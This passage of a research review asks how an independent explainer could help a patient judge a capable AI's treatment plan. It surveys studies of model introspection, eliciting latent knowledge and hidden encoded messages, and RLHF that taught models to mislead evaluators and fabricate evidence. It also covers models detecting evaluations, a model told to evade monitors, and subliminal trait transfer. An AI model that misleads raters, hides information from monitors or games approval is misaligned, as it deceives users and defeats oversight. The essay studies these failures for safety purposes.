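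Singh and colleagues also re-examined studies in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects anything. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a statement in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Models that had seemed able to detect tampering often reported tampering in these trials too. They had apparently detected something unusual but could not tell where it came from.

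This critique doesn't overturn the results of Mayne and colleagues or Li and colleagues, who both compared self-explanation with explanation by other models. Singh and colleagues also set a demanding standard for introspection, which requires a model to form representations of its own internal states. A patient doesn't need this, because a report can be accurate and useful to her however the model arrives at it. Her case still needs a comparison with other explainers, because a system's account of itself may look insightful when anybody with the same input could have produced it.

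### What could reconcile the results?

The small size of the effects may explain part of the disagreement. Mayne and colleagues' figures imply that their predictors were right roughly 70 per cent of the time without an explanation, so an advantage of 3 points in normalized gain amounts to about one more correct prediction in every hundred. Karvonen and colleagues tested each pair of models on roughly 1,400 to 1,500 questions. With that many questions, chance alone can move an accuracy by about 2 percentage points, so they could easily have missed an advantage as small as the one in the swapping experiment.

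That can't account for the 25-point gap on hints that Li and colleagues found with much the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure what does. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, since an earlier study with different models found none in a hint experiment, or that it may take more data to appear when the questions are more varied. A model has to learn how the target generally behaves before any special knowledge of itself can help, and it can learn that quickly if every question is about a hint.

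How developers train the model may also matter. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own behaviour and penalised it if that behaviour drifted during training. The behaviour still drifted somewhat, so the training examples gradually went out of date. Even so, the model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better than the old behaviour described in the examples. In the hint experiment, the explanations matched the new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases where the old and new behaviour conflicted. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

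Some forms of training seem to connect a model's explanations to its behaviour, while others only teach it to repeat a description. But Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty in a preliminary run, and it did not improve the model's predictions about itself. The most defensible reading for now is that privileged access can be large on narrow tasks after special training, but is small or absent for ordinary behaviour.

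### Would the results hold if the system had a reason to mislead?

None of these experiments gave the model being explained a reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues call their setting benign and leave open how faithfulness there relates to faithfulness in a model that tries to hide its reasoning. Li, Karvonen and their colleagues studied models with nothing to gain from a false description. OpenAI's tests of Astra come closest to providing such a reason, but the company told the model to evade its monitors, and the tests concern the model's written reasoning rather than explanations to a user.

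This weakens the case for letting the capable system explain itself. Its advantage over an outsider was only a few points when it had no stake in the answer. If developers had rewarded it whenever patients accepted its plans, it might easily slant its explanations enough to erase that advantage. But no experiment has measured this, and an outsider might also do worse with a system that concealed its reasons.

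Some encouraging evidence comes from *auditing games*, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and see whether an investigator can find it. Tools that read activations have helped investigators do this. Karvonen and colleagues think this is partly because a planted quirk looks out of place. For instance, if a model has learned to keep a particular word secret, that word may be active internally although it appears nowhere in the conversation. A system that has come to favour plans which patients readily accept might show no such obvious sign, because the idea of a patient's agreement would not be out of place in a medical plan.

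An explainer may do better with a dry run like the rover's than by reading activations. It could alter the patient's case so that she refuses any risk to her memory, then have the system produce a new plan. If the new plan leaves out two of the six drugs, the system probably associates those two with memory loss, whatever was written in the original plan. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations worked in much this way, and each took between 5 and 15 edits and cost one or two dollars.

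Like Scientist AI's Predictor, this method depends on someone thinking to ask about memory. A system might also respond differently if it detected that the altered case was a test, and Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models had detected they were being evaluated. Even an honest response would show only the capable system's prediction about the drugs, which may be wrong.

### Conveying what a plan will do: evidence from chess

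Chess allows a more direct test of whether people can understand the consequences of a plan they could not have devised. Programs have long played better than any human, and anyone who doubts a move can play on to see what happens.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach some of AlphaZero's knowledge to four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. They first searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that motivate a sequence of moves. They kept the concepts that contained something absent from human games and that another AI program could learn from examples. They then chose positions to illustrate each concept.

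Each grandmaster saw four positions for each of three or four concepts and picked a move in each position. Next, the team showed the grandmaster AlphaZero's preferred moves in those positions and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, the grandmaster faced new positions based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

All four players improved, from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. In total, that works out at 13 correct moves in 52 positions before the lesson and 24 after it.

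In one position, a grandmaster immediately put his bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a black pawn to advance, and then retreated it to that square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and a few moves later this made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. The grandmaster had not been able to find this plan, but he understood it after seeing the calculation. He called the bishop move "clever" and explained what it achieved.

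The players did not grasp every concept. One player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a similar position afterwards. The move favored space on the board over an extra pawn, and he rejected it because it seemed to let Black stay ahead in material. Players also sometimes mentioned the right move in their comments and then chose a more familiar one.

The study was small and had no comparison group of players who practised without AlphaZero's help. The positions in the final test may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that seemed teachable, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is as far beyond chess players as the anteater farm was beyond Conitzer's ants. They later published the work in a peer-reviewed journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Despite its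 limits, it is good evidence that experts can learn at least some of what a superhuman system knows.

The grandmasters learned from moves and calculations, with no explainer to put the ideas into words. A patient would need a verbal explanation because she doesn't have a lifetime of training to help her see the point of a regimen from a list of predicted blood values, and she can't spend hours on practice cases.

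Research on automatic chess commentary deals with that part of the problem. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019) trained a chess engine and a text generator together, on the view that a commentator has to know how to play. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) used the output of chess engines to control what a language model writes. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) took concepts from an expert chess model, selected the most important ones and had a language model such as GPT-4o turn them into commentary. This commentary matched or surpassed human commentary in quality.

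This result is encouraging for weaker explainers, because GPT-4o plays chess far worse than the leading engines but could still write about a position well when given the right material from an expert model. However, the evaluation judged the commentary and did not test whether it helped readers choose better moves. In the planning study by Fouilhé and colleagues, people preferred explanations from language models that did not measurably improve their decisions, so good commentary may not be enough to help people make better choices.

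Chess commentators can also use a second engine to check the expert model's judgment of a position within seconds. A medical explainer would have no such check for the six-drug regimen, and the patient can't see how the treatment turns out before she decides. Her explainer would have to learn from treatments whose effects doctors already know, then explain this one without that knowledge.

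## How can an explainer be trained when nobody can check its translation?

Developers usually train a model by rewarding its good answers, so someone has to be able to recognise a good answer. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a case in which nobody can. Suppose developers train a language model on large amounts of text in English and in Klingon, an alien language. No text exists in both languages and nobody speaks both. The model becomes fluent in each, so in some sense it knows enough to translate between them. Where English has no equivalent for a Klingon word, the model could at least explain, for instance, that the word refers to a small, frog-like animal. The difficulty is finding a reward that would make the model translate as well as it can.

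Human feedback doesn't show whether a translation is accurate when the raters can't read the original. A rater who knows no Klingon can judge English explanations of a Klingon sentence only by how good they sound.

Debate between two models has a different problem. Suppose one model claims that "qapla" means a great success and the other that it means a minor one. They can cite sentences that contain the word, but each sentence is weak evidence, and they can interpret it only if they agree on what its other words mean. The models may also be unable to say what evidence their translations are based on, just as someone who speaks Spanish and English can't list the texts from which she learned what a Spanish word means.

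Developers could instead ask the model to continue an English passage in which researchers have just worked out the meaning of a Klingon phrase. At best, the model would predict what human researchers would conclude, and their conclusion may be wrong.

Christiano suggested training a helper that assists a person in predicting the next word of a Klingon text, and rewarding the helper when she succeeds. A helper that taught her Klingon vocabulary would do well, but so would one that told her the next word without teaching her anything about what the text means. To exclude the second kind, developers need a *prior* over helpers, meaning a judgment made before training about which helpers are more plausible. For translation, a crude prior might be enough, such as the assumption that a helper should mostly explain what words mean. But Christiano saw no credible way to represent such a prior over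 complex programs, and he called the idea a vague hope.

### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave a more detailed argument about this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI runs the SmartVault, a building that uses sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. The AI contains a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for actions that this model will score highly.

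Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by what the camera would show. A sequence that lets a thief replace the diamond with a fake would look fine. But if the predictor's forecast of a diamond on camera depends on the fake, its computation must represent the fake somewhere. The problem is how to extract that information for the people who need it.

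Christiano and his co-authors add a *reporter*, a second output on the same network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. They might let a weak AI run the vault, since its attempts at tampering would be obvious, and hope that the reporter keeps telling the truth when a stronger AI takes over. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

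- The *direct translator* finds out from the predictor's internal state where the diamond is, and puts that into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted footage, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In every training case the person watching is right, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. If the labellers make a mistake, the data will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. The two reporters disagree only when the footage would fool a person, which is when that person most needs the reporter.

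The argument doesn't prove that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible, at first sight, that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already models what is going on. But they reject any training method if they can construct one coherent case in which it fails, because they want a method that works however capable models become. At the time, Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

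The same problem arises in the patient's case. Suppose the capable system internally predicts that the six-drug regimen will cause lasting memory loss in 1 patient in 50. Developers train an explainer on treatments that doctors understand, and reward it when its answers match the doctors'. A direct translator and a human simulator would give the same answers about all of those treatments. For the six-drug regimen, a direct translator would find the predicted memory loss and report it. A human simulator would instead report what a good doctor would conclude from the prescription, and since no doctor could foresee the memory loss, it would tell the patient that the drugs pose no known risk to her memory.

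The capable system's search could make this worse. If it looks for regimens that sound good in the explainer's description, it will tend to find ones whose harms doctors can't foresee. Similarly, a human simulator in the SmartVault would bring back the AI's incentive to tamper with the camera.

### Two attempts to rule out the human simulator

One proposal in the report is to have a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people who are watching. She knows what she did, so she can label the data. Suppose she exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the observers don't think of it. A reporter that imitates the observers will get this case wrong, while the direct translator will get it right. The medical equivalent might be a pharmacologist who writes prescriptions with harmful interactions that her colleagues would miss.

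This fails if the reporter learns to simulate a more thorough observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses. That observer would catch every trick the operator can invent, because the operator invents them with ordinary human knowledge, but would miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. In the patient's case, the explainer would find any interaction that a pharmacologist could have planted but miss the one in the regimen. Christiano and colleagues also consider using AI assistants to help people learn more science. This makes the simulated expert more knowledgeable, but training a neural network may discover some facts with far fewer resources than science can, even with assistants, and the reporter could still conceal those facts.

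The second attempt comes from a contest held in early 2022 by the Alignment Research Center, which published the original report. It offered prizes for new approaches and received 197 proposals. The center's *ELK prize results* describes how some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. They compared a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The footage is identical, so a human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, while a direct translator gives different answers.

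But a reporter can earn that reward by using the internal state as a random seed, the arbitrary number a program starts from when it generates random choices. The reporter works out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage, then uses the seed to pick one. Its answers vary with the internal state without conveying what that state represents. An explainer trained this way might warn some patients about memory loss and reassure others, regardless of whether their drugs cause it.

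A more elaborate proposal was to reward the reporter only for answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The obvious way for the reporter to cheat is to hide information in the phrasing of its answers that the second AI can learn to decode but a human reader can't. Entrants suggested ways to strip that information out. The Center thought these would make cheating much harder, but it could still describe cases where a reporter would succeed by encoding its message in details that can't be determined from the footage.

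### Does the argument apply to a separate explainer?

The reporter in the SmartVault example shares a network with the predictor, but an independent explainer is a separate model. How much of the argument applies to an independent explainer depends on what it takes as input.

If the explainer reads the capable system's activations, it could still learn either to translate them directly or to simulate a human, and separation probably makes honest translation harder. Li and colleagues found that unrelated models were worse than close relatives at describing Llama's activations. Separation may also weaken one of the more hopeful ideas in the original report, penalising reporters for using a lot of computation. The penalty is meant to favour a direct translator, which can reuse the predictor's work, over a human simulator, which has to reproduce a person's reasoning. A separate explainer would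 reduce that advantage because it would need extra computation to convert another model's activations into a form it can use.

An explainer that reads only the plan and the written reasoning can't translate an internal state it can't access. It could still learn to predict either what the drugs will do or what doctors would say about them. If the training labels come from doctors' judgments, and the doctors are right in every training case, the labels can't distinguish these two explainers, just as they couldn't distinguish the two reporters. This problem doesn't depend on how the models are connected.

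Developers could partly avoid this problem by training the explainer on what happened to patients instead of what doctors expected. Christiano and colleagues agree that having true labels for cases people would misjudge would help. A drug trial that tests memory will reveal a loss even if nobody predicted it. But a model trained on medical records learns to predict what gets recorded. If most trials never tested memory, the explainer would learn that reports of memory loss are rare, and it might reassure patients on that basis.

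### Rewarding approval

The easiest training signal to collect is probably whether patients accept the plan, followed by their ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train models to win this kind of approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards modelled on human evaluations. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with 3 minutes for each, and 10 programming students to judge the programs, with 10 minutes for each. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and could consult the passage or run the program.

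After training, the share of output that people judged correct rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, but the output's actual accuracy rarely improved. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65.1 per cent afterwards. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model had learned to write code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests. Nobody had asked either model to mislead anyone. A detector that had almost perfectly identified deliberately planted flaws in another model did no better than chance here.

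Those were small models from 2023, and the evaluators had little time, but later work supports the same conclusion. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse mathematically why such training makes models more inclined to agree with their users. To a first approximation, agreement increases if the model's original answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than those that don't. Raters who slightly prefer being told they are right can produce this gap. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that prevents the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible. The penalty might help a patient who asks, "These drugs are safe, aren't they?", but it would do less for one who has no opinion about the drugs and isn't told about the memory loss.

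*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on rewarding acceptance. The study used 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. A language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small amount for correct formatting.

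When the juror started at 10 per cent, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. It also increased invented pieces of evidence from about 1 per trial to more than 6. Inventing evidence carried over to conversations outside the training data, including one in which the model played a nutritionist advising a patient.

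Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. The models also didn't always seem to recognise when they were fabricating. As training went on, their fabrications became easier to recognise, but the models themselves became worse at recognising them.

The best remedy that Wei and colleagues found combined written guidance on acceptable methods, a small number of honest demonstrations and a penalty for misleading methods. The penalty depends on a judge who can compare each claim with the list of evidence, and nobody has such a list for the six-drug regimen. The juror was also a language model, and real patients may be harder to persuade. Even so, a developer who rewarded an explainer for every signature would be using much the same reward as the study.

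### Rewarding agreement with experts on easy cases

Developers could avoid those incentives by asking experts to label cases they understand, as in the SmartVault, and relying on the model to apply what it learns to harder ones. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalisation*. It has worked on various standard datasets, but in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues suspected that those datasets were too convenient.

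Their easy-to-hard method trained a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's activations for easy statements about which of two things is larger. The probe then had to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems. They also tested methods that use no correct labels.

In one experiment, when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. The character's opinion seems to have been more prominent in the model's activations than the punctuation, and the methods were more likely to detect it instead of the truth. This is a small-scale version of the human simulator's mistake, although no model in the experiment was trying to deceive anyone.

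Some results were better. When the easy-to-hard probe read the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model, it ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was only 67 per cent.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. Every method was about as confident about the value judgments as about the mathematics. An explainer with this fault might tell the patient that the regimen is worth the risk as firmly as it tells her the dose.

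Combining methods sometimes helped but didn't reliably solve any of these problems. The tests didn't include fine-tuning a whole model, which might do better. The more basic problem is that developers use these methods when they lack correct answers for the hard cases, so they may not notice a failure until it does harm.

### Rewarding what the reader can predict

Training could also reward an explainer for how well a reader can predict things after reading its explanation. Mayne and colleagues' normalized simulatability gain measures something similar for a model's behaviour, and *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a training method. A model describes how it handles a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination, and separately answers a request from that category. A panel of AI judges scores whether the answer fits the description, and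 training rewards descriptions that score well.

This raised an outside auditor's success rate at predicting the model's refusals from 36 to 92 per cent. In a simpler test, the model had learned to imitate a hundred biased coins, and the same kind of training taught it to state their biases. Its statements became more accurate even for ten coins left out of this training.

Pres and colleagues can compute the reward because they can sample the model's behaviour. They can also do the reverse and train the model to behave as described, which made their model safer. Neither option exists for a drug's effects, because the explainer can't sample the patient's future and its explanation won't change what the six drugs do to her.

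But the reward is easy to construct for treatments with known results. After reading the explanation, a test reader estimates her chance of being alive in five years, says what might happen to her memory and predicts what would change under a milder regimen. Developers compare her answers with the trial data and reward the explainer for their accuracy. The explainer gets the same reward whether a reader who understands the risk accepts or refuses the treatment. This makes accurate prediction a much better basis for reward than approval when the explainer is meant to support consent.

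Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers would be tempted to replace them with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can answer without using the explanations. For example, a model trained on information about a drug can answer questions about it correctly after being given a useless leaflet. One way to detect this is to compare the model's answers with and without the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did.

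The reward also can't be extended safely to treatments nobody understands. The Alignment Research Center considered rewarding a reporter when its answers help a person predict future video. The human simulator does very well on this test. It describes a world that works as the person expects and fits everything the camera will show, so her predictions are correct even if the diamond is gone. An explainer could likewise help a patient predict her monthly blood tests correctly by telling her a story in which her memory is safe, even if it isn't.

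### Training the reasoning and presenting models apart

Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal addresses a different effect of rewarding models for approval. One model, the "Mind", reasons at length and reaches a conclusion. Another, the "Face", reads that reasoning and writes the polished answer that the user sees. Developers reward the Face for answers that raters like. The Mind never has to sound good, so training should put less pressure on its written reasoning to look acceptable.

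In an experiment with this design, separating the two models made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings. The researchers were responding to evidence of *spillover*, in which training that judges only a model's final answers also changes the reasoning it writes before them. The extra computation was manageable, with runs in one setting taking about 30 per cent longer. The team used models of the same size for both roles and did not try to save computing power, and a smaller Face would need less of it.

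This arrangement protects the reasoning for people who monitor the Mind, but it puts the approval reward in the wrong place for the patient. She would talk to the Face, the model that developers have trained to please her. Kokotajlo also mentions a possible third model, trained to summarise the reasoning accurately. That model is much closer to an explainer, but somebody still has to reward it for accuracy.

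Developers can train an explainer even if nobody can check its translation, as long as they know the right answers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found that a model trained only to give correct answers to school mathematics problems wrote solutions that were hard for people to evaluate. Training it to convince a smaller model as well made its solutions easier to check, but it solved fewer problems, a drop known as the *legibility tax*.

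Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver for accuracy alone, then left it unchanged. A separate translator learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a smaller model, the verifier, could check them. For half of its training, the translator was put in a "sneaky" role, where it was shown the correct answer and had to argue for a wrong one. The verifier learned to tell sound solutions from sneaky ones, which made the translator's task harder.

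On 1,024 test problems, the translator gave the same final answer as the solver 99.8 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 56.9 per cent, compared with 57.0 per cent for the solver and 22.3 per cent for a single model trained to do both jobs. The single model couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the difference. Kim and Lee also prove that, if the game reaches equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts the translator's solutions only when they are correct.

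This is encouraging for a separately trained explainer, because the capable system loses no ability when another model does the explaining. But Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if it doesn't give the solver's reasons. They tested no human readers, and the solver was wrong on 43 per cent of the problems, so a translator that matched it was usually wrong on those too. The verifier's training also required a known correct answer to every problem. Developers could find such answers for many existing treatments, but not for the six-drug regimen.

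## What makes an explainer independent?

Nobody can check an explainer's account of the six-drug regimen, so much of its value to the patient depends on whether the explainer avoids the capable system's mistakes and has no stake in her consent. A model with a different name, from a different company, may not meet both conditions, because an explainer can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. Each kind of dependence causes a different kind of failure.

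| Part of independence | What can go wrong without it | Example from the regimen |
|---|---|---|
| Model lineage and weights | Both models have the same blind spots, and hidden traits pass between them more easily | Both overlook how two of the drugs interact |
| Training data | Both learn the same false or incomplete facts | Neither has read about a trial that tested memory |
| Reward | Both gain when the patient agrees | The explainer learns to play down the memory loss |
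| Developer and owner | Somebody who profits from the plan can alter or replace the explainer | The company withdraws a version that makes more patients refuse |
| Source of information about the plan | The explainer can only repeat what the capable system discloses | It never finds out about the milder version |
| Memory shared across cases | Old errors carry over, and the two systems can adapt to each other | A mistaken note about one patient reassures the next |

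*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) divides independence in a similar way when one AI writes software and another checks it. It calls vendor labels "weak evidence of independence" because vendors train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and evaluate against the same tests. It recommends measuring how much two models' failures overlap, and measuring again whenever either model changes.

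### How often would both systems miss the same flaw?

Suppose the capable system misses a serious side effect with probability *p* and the explainer misses it with probability *q*. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss it with probability *pq*. Usually they are related, and the correlation *ρ* expresses how strongly:

*ρ* = (P(both miss) − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

Rearranging this gives the probability that matters to the patient:

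P(both miss) = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

If each system misses one serious side effect in five, the probability that both miss a given side effect is 0.04 when *ρ* is 0, 0.12 when it is 0.5 and 0.2 when it is 1. When the capable system has overlooked a side effect, the explainer will catch it 80 per cent of the time if their errors are uncorrelated, 40 per cent of the time if the correlation is 0.5, and never if it is 1, although the explainer's overall accuracy is the same in all three cases.

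Developers can reduce the risk by making the explainer more accurate or by making its errors less like the capable system's. In this example, starting from a correlation of 0.5, halving either the explainer's miss rate or the correlation lowers the chance of a shared miss from 0.12 to 0.08.

### How correlated are the errors of real models?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, called Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, the answers matched 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random picking. On the other leaderboard, they matched 42 per cent of the time on average, compared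 with 13 per cent for random picking.

After Kim and colleagues allowed for other features of the models, coming from the same company raised the rate of shared errors by only 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models made more of the same mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. On Helm, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both failed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A hospital that bought its capable system from one of these companies and its explainer from the other would have had almost no protection on those questions.

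Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They measured how often two models give the same answer, then subtracted the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show by chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, independent explainers will become harder to find as AI systems improve.

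Neither measure can go into the formula, which depends on whether two models fail on the same cases. Kohli (2026) later measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and a model counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Differences in difficulty between items would produce some correlation by themselves, but they explain little of it. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average fell to 0.06.

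In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between models was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. It was 0.53 and 0.40 for models of the same family, and 0.46 and 0.38 for models of different families. On these figures, choosing an explainer from another family would reduce the correlation only slightly.

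If two systems each miss 20 per cent of side effects and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, there is about a 10 per cent chance that both miss a given side effect, two and a half times the chance if their errors were unrelated. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these rates for new drug regimens. The correlation could well be higher for a danger that no published study mentions.

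Studies in narrower fields found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered legal questions wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs by different models often failed on the same inputs, though less often than programs by the same model. Combining programs by different models brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

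*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared single answers from small models that were asked to estimate quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the dataset, while those from two different models correlated at 0.37 to 0.60. Models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. So a second copy of the capable system would make a very poor explainer, and a different model would be clearly better, but choosing one from a different family may add little more.

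Developers could choose an explainer by its behaviour instead of its brand. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They estimated how many patterns two models' answers shared by measuring how much smaller a compression program could make the answers together than separately. Pairs that shared fewer patterns tended to make fewer of the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests. After correction for chance, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. The association is modest, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. However, the method doesn't require access to either model's weights.

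### Favouring familiar text

An explainer that reads the capable system's reasoning has to judge whether that reasoning is sound. Language models tend to rate text like their own higher, though researchers disagree about how strong this tendency is.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families make 9,312 choices between pairs of answers. No model judged its own answers. Because a strong family deserves to win more often, the team compared different judges' support for the same family's answers. Each family received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. The judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent. Much of the favouritism may therefore be a preference for familiar wording.

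*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports the same bias for medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and ranked answers from its family higher by about the same amount. The bias was about 8 per cent smaller when the judges could see which model had written each answer, so hiding the names did not solve the problem.

The effect isn't universal, however. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by each of the five. The models preferred their own text to other models' text by 1.9 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiment would probably have detected a preference of about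 3.4 points.

The models did share a preference for text written by models. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time. A patient's explainer could have this preference even if it came from an unrelated company, and could therefore find the capable system's case for the regimen more persuasive than a doctor would.

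Models may also agree on what is important, and therefore on which facts an explainer should treat as material. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared models' judgments with those of human readers. After correction for chance, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, agreed with each other about five times as much as two readers did. On the same measure, agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. If readers differ that much, two models that agree on what matters may both be wrong about what matters to a particular patient.

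### Traits that pass through training data

If developers train the explainer on the capable system's own output, such as thousands of its existing plans and explanations, the explainer could pick up that system's traits, as an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) suggests. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student, which started from the same base model as the teacher, often came to name owls as its favourite animal. Researchers call this *subliminal learning* because the trait passes through data that seems unrelated to it.

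Cloud and colleagues found that the effect requires teacher and student to share a base model. Their mathematical explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate any of the other's outputs also moves its weights towards the other's. This does not happen when the models start from different weights.

Later experiments mostly support the condition, though not as an absolute rule. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters passed on part of this skill through ordinary answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base gained 16.8 percentage points in accuracy, and 32.5 in a second version of the experiment. A student with a different base reached 9.5 per cent accuracy, against 9.3 per cent for a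 comparison student whose teacher had no special training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, nevertheless detected weak transfer between small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. They counted the training runs in which a student ended up preferring the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison student did. When the teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97 per cent of runs, with a typical increase in those runs of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different order, it happened in 19 per cent of runs, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

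The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it results from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and it usually disappeared when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues agree that LoRA makes transfer much stronger. With the same data from a teacher that favoured cats, a fully trained student named the cat 3 per cent of the time, and a student with the smallest LoRA adapter did so 87 per cent of the time. But they attribute this to LoRA's tendency to favour simple solutions, since other techniques with that tendency also strengthened transfer. Tang and colleagues obtained some transfer without LoRA.

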